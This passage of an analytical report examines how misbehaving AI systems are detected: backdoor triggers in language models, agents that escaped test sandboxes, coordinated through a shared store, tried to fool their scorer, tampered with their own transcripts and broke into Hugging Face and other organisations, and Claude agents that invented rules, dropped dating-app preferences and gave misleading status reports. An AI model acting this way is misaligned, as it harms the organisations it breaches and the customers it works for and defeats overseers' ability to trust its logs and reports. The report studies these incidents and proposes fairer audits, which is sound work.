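A trigger is easier to find if inexact versions of it also work. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words also set off the harmful behaviour in the models tested, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers examined a copy of the sleeper-agent design built on Llama-2-7B, a small open model. Their method turned up phrases about deployment that were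 close to the real trigger, but none produced the planted response. An investigator would have had a good clue but no misbehaviour to show as evidence.

### Scanning the weights

Researchers have therefore tried to find triggers inside a model instead of guessing them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one such tool, Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner. The scanner first tries to make the model repeat examples it memorised when someone planted the behaviour. It then looks for text that recurs in those examples and ranks each piece by its effect on the model's answers and internal attention. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It works mainly on fixed phrases and is not guaranteed to find a trigger.

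*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a scan that ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger by doing a calculation on the model's weights, without running the model. In 14 of 14 ordinary cases, the top candidate belonged to the trigger, though 14 successes are compatible with a true rate as low as about 81 per cent. The two models tested, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are tiny. DeepSeek-R1, at 671 billion parameters, is nearly 2,000 times as large as SmolLM2-360M. In eight models built to resist the scan, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, although it still ranked first in some individual parts of the weights.

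Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to misbehave, which doesn't require knowing the trigger. In controlled sleeper-agent models, simple detectors ranked a random bad case above a random harmless one more than 99 per cent of the time. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that this result may not carry over to other kinds of model.

Experiments with harmless triggers support that caution. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after a Latin phrase. The paper reports that language detectors still read the model's internal state as English through most of the later stages, so a defence looking for signs of French there would have missed the switch. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes features in similar models that identified triggered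 prompts almost perfectly, but some did not control the response. Both research teams knew the trigger before they began.

Customers with only API access can't use these scanners. They could try to make a closed model repeat memorised text, the first step in Microsoft's scanner, but they couldn't complete its ranking. Nobody seems to have shown that any of these methods can find an unknown trigger in a model as large as DeepSeek-R1.

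### How much depended on open weights

CrowdStrike's main measurement needed only prompts and answers, so researchers could run the same test through an API, as Booz Allen did for some of its models. But having the weights let CrowdStrike run the raw model itself, which ruled out a filter on DeepSeek's servers as the cause. Running it this way also prevented DeepSeek from changing the model during the test or recognising the testers and treating them differently. Anyone with enough hardware can still repeat the test on the same weights, whereas the vendor of a closed model may have withdrawn the version that was tested.

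Even so, researchers did not determine the cause from the weights. To do that, they would probably need DeepSeek's training data and records, which the company did not release with the model.

Security researchers can also examine the parts of a closed product that run on a customer's computer. *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had quietly added software to Claude Code to watch customers based in China. A developer found the software by taking the program apart. The editorial calls it a backdoor, while a member of the Claude Code team said it was an experiment to prevent account abuse and detect attempts to copy the model. Nobody could have found instructions that existed only on Anthropic's servers this way.

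Security researchers add most to customers' own checks by comparing thousands of programs and studying a model's internal activity, which most customers won't do. But a customer worried about being singled out has an advantage over researchers because it only needs to test one possible trigger, its own name. It can request the same programs with its name and with an invented one. Detecting an effect as large as the one for Tibet would take about 820 samples and someone to grade them. The test would still miss a trigger unrelated to the customer's name. CrowdStrike similarly advises companies to test an assistant in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks aren't enough.

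## How the AI agents' intrusions of 2026 were discovered

In 2026, AI agents that developers were testing or using internally got into several other organisations' computer systems. Unlike CrowdStrike's researchers, who were looking for a fault, these organisations were unprepared. The agents were not products turned against the customers who had bought them, but no other cases come as close to showing how outsiders fare when many AI agents misbehave together. One victim noticed within days, while at least two others noticed nothing until the developer told them.

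### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit security flaws: GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells, and a research model that it never meant to release. The test, called ExploitGym, ran in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' models have. OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 describes how agents running on these models began escaping the sandbox on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

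Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on Thursday 16 July. The company's monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from the daily noise, flagged the break-in by connecting several signals. The disclosure dates this only to "earlier this week". According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents first acted early on 9 July and last acted on the afternoon of Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. Detection therefore took at most four and a half days, or about two days counting from the serious break-in on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

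The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It used language models to work out the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines.

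Hugging Face correctly concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, because thousands of actions came from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing which model was responsible. It suggested either a hosted model whose safety limits someone had broken or an open model with no such limits. Both guesses were wrong, because the attack came from an AI system that had escaped from another company's safety test.

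### What only OpenAI's records could show

Six weeks later, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. By the end of 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

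Hugging Face could not have learned any of this from its own records, which covered only what happened on its systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's detailed timeline from late July, and even that refers to "the agent" in the singular. This matters for the takeover argument because outsiders who see one agent misbehave will react differently from outsiders who know that hundreds have organised themselves.

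The agents' motive was also clearest from the inside. Many had mistakenly been given an impossible task, and they were looking for a general way to fool the program that scored them. They believed this program would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not solved the task as intended. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had probably never built that check, but hundreds of agents tried to get around it, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of those attempts. The attack's main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked.

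In its first statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had given a slightly different motive, that the models were trying to take the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. Hugging Face also thought the agent was trying to cheat on its test. Both companies were broadly right, but only the agents' written reasoning showed what kind of cheating they were attempting. A criminal gang after the same data might have left much the same traces on Hugging Face's servers.

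The agents' reasoning also showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway, which an outsider would want to know when deciding how worried to be.

### Warnings that OpenAI did not act on

OpenAI had far better records than Hugging Face, but it did not use them in time. In May, agents in training started leaving each other notes in the software store. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent doing this and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue.

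On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the store, and it stopped working. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control over it. OpenAI took it offline, closed the gaps it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. A day later, agents found another way to exchange messages. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or see what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

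Two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's staff had seen coordinated misbehaviour and correctly traced it to a particular test, but they treated it mainly as a security fault to patch. An outsider was the first to recognise the attack, although people usually expect a developer to find such a problem first because it has complete logs and every reason to protect itself.

### How the two companies made the connection

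On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Neither company knew that OpenAI's own agents were responsible.

Two days later another alert went off at OpenAI. Agents had broken into more of the company's infrastructure, and nobody linked this to Hugging Face at first. While investigating on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored in an account on an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, but Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its own investigation.

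These matches settled the attribution. Until then, Hugging Face had known what the attacker did but not who it was, and OpenAI had not known how its agents got the credentials. The attribution came a week after the attack ended and depended partly on luck, because the activity that set off the alert on 19 July had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone that day, making the connection might have taken much longer, although Hugging Face already had the server's name.

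Hugging Face found the attack on its own systems, and OpenAI's security team found the agents' activity inside OpenAI. The two sides later seemed to disagree about who had found the problem. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to Insurance Journal (2026), Reuters had reported that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had contained the attack, called the FBI and gone public. OpenAI said the Reuters account contained inaccuracies but did not answer when asked what they were. OpenAI's own report from August gives the same order of events as Reuters.

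### How far the outside review can be trusted

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and worked from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. This was too much for three people to read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they say the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what they published, but they say they noted in the text every removal that was important to their conclusions.

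Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also describes the review as limited to the week of the attack. The investigators did not examine the May incidents or how OpenAI conducted its own investigation, so the account of the missed warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The account is easier to believe because it embarrasses the company, but nobody outside has checked whether it is complete. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the review's terms and wanted the kind of access that official investigators get after an air crash.

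The agents also spent a lot of effort on ways to alter or delete their own transcripts. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, some entries showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the tampering the investigators found was small in scale and was meant to fool the scoring program, but it would have misled a human investigator just as well. Earlier sections treat logs as the best evidence that customers have, which is true only if the agent cannot write to them.

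### Cases in which the developer told the victim

OpenAI's statement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that provided the test environment. It therefore mostly took what it found online for part of the exercise.

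The earliest of these intrusions happened in April. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, found all three cases by the next day and notified the victims on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Later in its post, Anthropic writes that the affected organisations had not detected the activity, which seems to cover all three, but it was still trying to reach the third, so whether that one had noticed is best treated as unknown.

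In one of the three cases, someone outside Anthropic noticed part of what had happened. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public registry for Python code, and the package ran on 15 real computers. The registry's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour. The registry did not attribute the package to Claude, presumably taking it for one more malicious upload among many, and Anthropic learned of the incident only when it searched its own records.

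In the other important case, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal on 18 June. The portal is run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicines. It opened non-public files as well as public ones, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September and called it the first known case of AI hacking a government network, according to Egypt Independent's *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* (2026). He also criticised OpenAI for telling the government so late. An Australian task force is investigating what the agent saw and whether it reached other systems. It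 is unclear whether Services Australia had noticed anything itself in the three months between the breach and the announcement.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another case, which it had found in its own tests. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute had deliberately given models internet access without telling them to stay off it, and Claude Mythos 5 then took unauthorised actions on real systems. The institute is independent of Anthropic, but it was running the agent in this test, so it had the kind of records a developer usually has.

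| Case | When it happened | Who found it first | When they found it | Public disclosure | Did the victim notice before being told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, by OpenAI agents | 9–13 July | Hugging Face | By 13 July | 16 July | Yes |
| Three organisations, by Claude models | From April | Anthropic | 23–24 July | 30 July | No for two, unclear for the third |
| Medicare portal, by an OpenAI agent | 18 June | Apparently OpenAI | Between 18 June and 23 September | 23 September | Unclear |
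| UK AI Security Institute's tests | Unclear | The institute | By 4 August | 4 August | Unclear |

*Wait, AI is hacking government networks now?* (Ghoshal, 2026) also links Google and Meta to breaches by AI. It is unclear who first noticed those breaches.

Hugging Face probably noticed because the attack on it was so conspicuous, with hundreds of agents and thousands of actions over a few days, and because it is a technology company that already had AI watching its systems. Anthropic's worst case consisted of four test runs in which an AI took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a database. Companies face crude online break-in attempts all the time, and an intrusion of that size would be easy to overlook whether a person or an AI was behind it.

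### Why Anthropic had missed them too

Anthropic had the transcripts of the April intrusion for about three months before anyone noticed what was in them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring had largely left out tests, especially those run with outside firms. The company watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but it generally used automated tools to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

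Sampling works badly for something this rare. Six bad runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If a company reviews a random share f of its runs, its chance of including at least one of the six is about

1 − (1 − f)^6.

A sample of one run in a hundred would have had a 6 per cent chance of including any of the intrusions. For a 95 per cent chance, Anthropic would have had to review 39 per cent of the runs, or about 55,000 transcripts, and then recognise the intrusion among them. It found the cases quickly in July because it searched all the runs and knew what to look for. Anthropic has since deployed a program that monitors tests in real time, blocks an agent that tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, and alerts a person.

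### Why these cases do not give a detection rate

The table contains only intrusions that somebody found, so its average lag is not evidence that people generally discover rogue agents within a few weeks or months. Suppose that agents broke into 100 organisations, and that ten noticed within a week and the other 90 never did. If nobody searched the developers' logs, the public record would contain only the ten cases caught within a week, and it would look as though victims always notice.

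Short lags are also overrepresented in the record because the intrusions are so recent. If someone discovers a June 2026 intrusion in 2028, the lag will be about two years, but no table can include it yet.

To measure how often victims notice intrusions, one would have to start with intrusions that came to light in some other way, such as a developer's search of its own logs, and ask every victim whether it already knew. Anthropic's review comes close to this, and neither of the two victims with a clear answer had noticed. That is very weak evidence, because even if victims noticed 77 per cent of such intrusions, two misses in a row would still happen about 5 per cent of the time. Hugging Face could be included, since OpenAI's investigation found the stolen credentials separately, and the count would then be one victim out of three that noticed. This is the right kind of data, but both samples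 are far too small, and developers could collect many more cases.

Many cases seem to remain uncounted. Calcalist's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's review had found more agents that got out of their test environments. By 28 July OpenAI had acknowledged that agents used exposed credentials to get into accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and into a few more accounts in other tests. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, November 2026) mentions agents that reached a research organisation's non-public data and altered a third party's database.

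The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies, some of which never left the company and so had no outside victim. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, including what in the models' training led to them. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* says that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches by their agents. It gives no source for this figure, and a count that high would probably include many trivial events, so it is not a reliable estimate.

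Almost all the known cases can be traced to Hugging Face, which noticed an attack and published what it knew. Four days later OpenAI recognised the agents as its own, and two days after OpenAI's announcement Anthropic began the search that uncovered intrusions going back to April. This is good evidence that outside detection works, because a single alert victim led two developers to search their records. It is also a little alarming that without that victim, the April intrusions might still be unknown.

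### Agents that do not need to break in

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the safeguards on their public products would have caught or blocked this behaviour. That is plausible for attacks this crude, but neither company has shown that it holds for an agent that is trying to avoid them. These cases also differ in a more basic way from a product that turns on its users. Hugging Face's monitoring was designed to detect outsiders in its systems, as these agents were, whereas a customer's own agent has a login and permission to use it.

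In a post that ITPro quotes, Zack Korman asked whether a firm would notice if a developer gave OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a long task and walked away, and the agent began to attack Hugging Face. Korman, who found the gap in Copilot's audit log and now runs the security company Embroidery, thinks firms without good monitoring could easily miss it.

TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* describes a small accidental leak. An engineer asked a coding assistant to check some changes to a program, and the project's instructions directed the assistant to a file for one access token. The file also held passwords for the company's live systems. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. NordLayer, which sells a tool for monitoring AI use and so benefits from such stories, found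 the leak. Because the engineer had asked for the work and the instructions pointed to the file, nothing would have triggered an alarm designed to catch intruders.

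## Keeper's audit of Claude and the sabotage accusations of November 2026

On 27 November 2026 the head of Keeper, a company that uses AI to match people for dates, accused Claude of sabotaging its software. Unlike the intruders at Hugging Face, the Claude agents had authorized access, because Keeper was using them to write its code. Keeper says the agents discarded some members' preferences about looks, against its staff's instructions, and that nobody noticed for about five weeks. Keeper's published records are fairly good evidence that this happened, but poor evidence that Claude intended harm.

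### Keeper's account

Developers had been complaining for days that Claude was sabotaging their machine learning work. Jake Kozloski, Keeper's chief executive, then asked Gemini 4 Neon, a new Google model, to audit Keeper's code "for subtle sabotage by Anthropic models". Neon reported that Claude had added rules to ignore members' stated skin-tone preferences and had deliberately damaged a second model, which estimates IQ.

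Hours later Kozloski posted a timeline and four redacted exhibits. One of his engineers had collected the material from Claude's work logs, the company's Slack messages and the code history, and Neon, the AI auditor that made the accusation, had summarised it. The accusing side therefore chose and summarised the evidence. The table follows the timeline as Freedom Bunker reports it. Helper agents are additional copies of Claude that do parts of a job for the main agent.

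| Date | What happened, according to Keeper |
|---|---|
| 15 October | An engineer told Claude to test every looks preference that members list, including skin tone. |
| 20 October | Keeper's machine-learning lead said to keep every preference unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. About an hour later one helper agent set ethnicity aside by default, calling it a "protected trait", and some 30 minutes after that a second did the same with skin tone. |
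| 22 October | Claude shortened a Slack update for Keeper's leaders, which still mentioned the exclusion of ethnicity but no longer that of skin tone. Claude told the engineer that skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later its review agent said a human should decide, but the agent fixing the code deleted them anyway. |
| 19 November | In a draft Slack message, Claude assured the lead that the system included all the preferences. It noted 11 minutes later that, in a sample of members, one in seven no longer had any usable preference about looks. |
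| 20 November | A different AI agent applied the rule to a new task. |

Keeper says that about 6.5 per cent of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who had asked for light skin and blue eyes lost the preference for blue eyes too. Nearly a quarter of the discarded preferences also included other traits. Claude had noted a figure of one in seven, or about 14 per cent, which is more than twice Keeper's, but the sample behind it may have included members who never described any looks.

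The exhibits include the live code, which contains a list named PROTECTED_FIELDS; the record of the change, which lists Claude Opus 5.5 as co-author; and a short automatic test confirming that the software drops the preference for light skin and blue eyes. These are the best evidence in the case, because any programmer can see what the code does without relying on Neon's judgement. The same rule dropped preferences about features Keeper's model doesn't track, such as freckles, so part of it looks like ordinary data cleaning.

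Kozloski has offered to share his screen with independent researchers, but according to Mint he had not released the logs behind his claim about the IQ model, so the only support for that claim so far is Neon's own account.

### One line in a review summary

Kozloski had invited two people to check the logs. One of them, who posts as Crémieux, argued that "silently" was an overstatement. Claude had told the engineer on 22 October that the fix dropped those preferences, and one line in the summary sent with the code for review also mentioned it, but nobody at Keeper caught it.

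Kozloski answered that no human had read every line, "only an automated bot". Keeper ships about a million lines a week, so if a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, it would need more than 60 full-time reviewers. He added that nobody had asked for the rule, and that a paying customer shouldn't need people to watch for such things.

Crémieux seems right about the word. An agent trying to hide the change would hardly have named the list PROTECTED_FIELDS, written a test to confirm the rule worked and told the engineer about it. But Kozloski has a real grievance, because Claude had said the same day that the preferences would stay, and the update for Keeper's leaders left out skin tone.

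His charge that Claude lied in November is weaker. He wrote that Claude told staff every preference was live "when it knew the opposite was true", but in his own timeline Claude drafted the reply 11 minutes before it noted the missing preferences. An agent in a new session may also know nothing of what an earlier one did in October. It is unclear whether Claude or anyone else then corrected the reply, which would matter a lot.

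Kozloski also says Claude denied deleting the preferences when engineers asked it directly, according to Head Topics' *Keeper CEO Accuses Anthropic AI of Sabotaging Dating Matchmaking Code*. That is hard to reconcile with the message of 22 October, unless the denial came from another session. Other critics pointed to the words "unless you say yes" in the logs and said Keeper's engineers had ignored a request for permission. Kozloski replied that the line was about a different question. Outsiders can't settle either point from redacted extracts.

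Keeper could have caught the fault on the first day without an AI auditor by counting how many members had a usable looks preference before and after the change. Claude's note of 19 November contained roughly that count, but Keeper acted only after Neon's audit eight days later.

### Anthropic's explanation

Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team replied on X late on 27 November, US time, that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work." He blamed "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made for itself during a long task, and said Anthropic had seen this in its own work. He suggested asking Claude to review and remove such rules, and said the company was working on the problem.

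Some accusers suspected that the cause was the limits on AI research that Anthropic had trained into Fable 5.2 and disclosed in November. Arbus said that these limits reduce what the model can do but do not make it spoil anyone's work. He also said that models without that training, such as Opus 5.5, can be overcautious too. Since Keeper's code refers to Opus 5.5, the Fable limits are unlikely to explain what happened in Keeper's case.

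Overcaution fits Keeper's timeline fairly well. One agent made up a rule, another extended it and a third treated it as settled. "Protected" is a term from anti-discrimination law, so the first agent may have taken a principle meant for employers and landlords and applied it to a dating app. Anthropic also had nothing obvious to gain from dropping skin-tone preferences. However, the explanation comes from the accused company, and in the same post Arbus confirmed that the company had secretly weakened some of Fable 5's answers in June.

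Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc, a movement for faster technological progress, cited that history when he asked Anthropic for independent tests showing that Claude doesn't sabotage machine-learning research. The closest existing test may be a study by the UK AI Security Institute, which Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* summarises. The institute gave four earlier Claude models research tasks with a chance to undermine them, and none did so unprompted. When testers started the models partway through jobs that already contained some sabotage, one of them, Mythos Preview, continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases. The study predates Opus 5.5 and deals with safety research, so it can't rule out what Keeper alleges.

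Another claim seemed to contradict Anthropic's denial. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, cites the Mythos 5.2 system card as showing that the model quit without running an experiment in 63 per cent of research tests. A Russian report, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), limits this figure to "medium" sessions on open-ended research tasks. It takes "medium" to mean difficulty, though it could also mean the reasoning-effort setting. The report also says that Mythos 5.2 left feasible coding work unfinished in 6 to 13 per cent of medium and high sessions, compared with 4 per cent for Fable 5.1, and that changes to Mythos's instructions could reduce the early stops.

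These second-hand figures deserve caution, and 63 per cent is not the share of all research tasks that the model abandons. Even if the figure is accurate, it is weak evidence about Keeper, where a different model did extra work that nobody wanted. Quitting early is also one of the easiest failures for a user to notice, because the experiment is missing.

### Audits that ask for sabotage

Kozloski said he had simply told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code. That prompt suggested both the wrongdoing and the culprit. Language models tend to give users what they ask for, and any large codebase contains odd decisions that an auditor could describe as sabotage.

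Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of companies have sabotaged code, and that an auditor asked to find sabotage reports some in 95 per cent of those companies and in half of the rest. The chance that a report of sabotage is true is then

0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.50) ≈ 0.019,

or about 2 per cent. If a neutral prompt cut the false reports from 50 to 5 per cent, the chance would rise to about 16 per cent. Customers whose audits found nothing also had little reason to post about it, so the public saw mostly the alarming results.

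The leading prompt casts more doubt on Neon's verdict than on its discovery. The rule is in Keeper's code regardless of what Neon was looking for, and Kozloski might not have found it for months without the audit. But Neon's claim that Claude acted intentionally depends on judgement, which the prompt could easily have swayed.

Other audits had the same problem. A developer known as Wappy, who is building software to run AI models, asked Neon to find where Claude Opus had put up "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense". Neon classed 142 of 413 Opus changes to one part of his project as "security theater". But some of his evidence doesn't depend on Neon's classifications. His graphics processors were idle 74 to 84 per cent of the time while Claude agents kept checking their inboxes, and later sessions obeyed limits that earlier ones had invented. That evidence supports Anthropic's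 account of overcaution at least as well as it supports sabotage.

Youssof Al Toukhi, who runs a mobile games studio, said Claude had broken advertising tracking for 60 per cent of his test players by treating a four-day-old draft consultation paper as law. He counted 58 such policies in his game. His own audit attributed about 40 of them to AI agents and the rest to teammates or to defaults that nobody had built yet. Whether 40 is a lot depends on how much of the game the agents wrote. If they wrote 70 per cent of it, they were no more prone to adding such policies than anyone else.

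A rival company's model may flag a rule that a second copy of Claude would accept, but using it as the auditor creates a conflict of interest. Google competes with Anthropic, and the accusations advertised Neon as the safer choice. Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who has worked with Anthropic, built a tool called DoNotSabotage that sends Claude's work to Neon or to OpenAI's Astra instead. Nobody has shown that Neon is biased against Claude, but nobody seems to have checked, for example by asking it to look for sabotage in code that Gemini wrote.

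The problem at Keeper went beyond a lack of suspicion among the Claude agents. Claude's review agent had said that a human should decide, but another agent went ahead without waiting for one.

### Unequal comparisons and chatbot confessions

Astropulse, an artist who makes image-generating models for pixel art, posted pictures from two models. The one Claude had helped him build still produced broken figures after 24,000 training steps, while the one built with Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. He wrote, "Tests passed, it all looked good from my side," but said that Claude had ignored explicit instructions, built something different from what it described and given the model too few high-resolution examples.

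Arbus replied that this was not a side-by-side test, because the Neon session had started from Claude's work. If so, Neon could build on what Claude had got right and learn from what had failed. Training steps are also comparable only if the two models have the same size, data and settings. Astropulse's earlier project with Claude had gone well, but the model built in that project was smaller and may have been easier to train. The pictures are still a good reason to look for a fault in the first model. Astropulse said he was collecting material to send to Anthropic, which had asked for his session IDs.

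Other users treated Claude's own words as proof. One pressed Claude about the Keeper story until it wrote, "That was sabotage of that user, full stop." It added that it could not confirm or rule out a motive. This copy of Claude had not written Keeper's code and knew only what the user told it, so its answer was an opinion about a news story.

Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, argued that asking a model about its own behaviour proves nothing, according to El Observador's *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos*. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* reports that a chatbot will nearly always apologise when an annoyed user confronts it after a bad session, even if its original choice was right. The flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025 showed how far a model can go to agree with its user. Breunig still thinks Anthropic has lost the trust of people working at the forefront of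 AI.

His argument also applies to denials. If Claude had told every user it would never sabotage anything, that would be no better evidence of innocence. What a model wrote while working is more useful, because it can be compared with what the model did next. Keeper's case is therefore stronger than most of the others, since it has messages from October as well as complaints from November.

### What a fair audit would need

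No one seems to have published an independent examination of Keeper's full logs since the accusations. Kozloski's offer of a live screen share would help, but he would still decide what to show. An examiner needs a complete copy of the code's history, the session transcripts, the instructions each agent received, and the names and settings of the models. Keeper should save all of this before it repairs anything. It should also send Anthropic the session identifiers so that the two companies can compare records, because the Claude Code complaints showed that customer and vendor can each see facts the other can't.

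The prompt should not mention sabotage or Anthropic. It could ask the auditor to list every place where the code departs from a written requirement, quote the code and the requirement, and note whether anyone told the staff. With that prompt, the auditor would have found the skin-tone rule just as well, and the question of motive could be left for later.

The auditor also shouldn't know who wrote each sample. Someone would remove the names and mix Claude's code with code that other models and people wrote for similar tasks. Some samples should contain deliberate faults, to count the auditor's misses, and others should be clean, to measure its false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a test of this kind at Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage the company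 and did not flag two harmless ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, which made the task easier. With only two harmless models tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 78 per cent. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent would take about 60 clean samples without a false alarm.

People who don't know the author should then check each departure the auditor reports and decide whether the instruction was clear, whether the change broke it and whether the agent disclosed it. At Keeper they could do this for one rule in an afternoon, but not for a million lines a week.

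Finding the cause requires an experiment. Keeper could restore the code as it stood on 15 October and give Claude and several other models the same instructions many times. If Claude dropped the preferences in 30 per cent of runs and another model in 10 per cent, about 60 runs of each would probably reveal the difference, according to the formula applied earlier to the ChatGPT update of October 2026. Repeating the runs with hair colour in place of skin tone would show whether the subject mattered. If Claude dropped both equally often, ideology would be a poor explanation.

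The same design could test the more serious accusation, that Claude sabotages work that competes with Anthropic. Testers would give Claude matched programming tasks, some for training a language model and some for an unrelated purpose, and allow for each version's disclosed limits. If Claude is overcautious, it should add unwanted rules in both kinds of task and mostly stop when a user tells it to drop them. If it is sabotaging work on Anthropic's behalf, the sabotage should be concentrated in the competing tasks and continue after that instruction. Claude might recognise the experiment and behave well until it ended, so finding no sabotage would be weaker evidence than finding some.

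## What is lost when AI systems do the checking

Keeper's chief executive said that only a bot had read every line of the code that contained Claude's unwanted rule. Other companies also rely on AI reviewers, because AI writes code faster than people can read it. These reviewers catch many ordinary faults that nobody would otherwise have looked for. But different models often make the same mistakes, and a copy of a misaligned model is a poor judge of that model's work.

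### One company's review queue

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a business software company whose chief technology officer set engineers a target in June 2025 of doubling their output with AI within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

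By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company attributed about 90 per cent of them to AI. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests in total but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, and AI reviewers covered most of the difference.

| What happened to a pull request | Share before the shift | Share after it |
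|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| People approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

A smaller share of pull requests received a written comment from a person, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number with such a comment was still roughly 1.7 times as high. People were therefore not reviewing less in total, though the number of pull requests that no person reviewed at all rose about ninefold.

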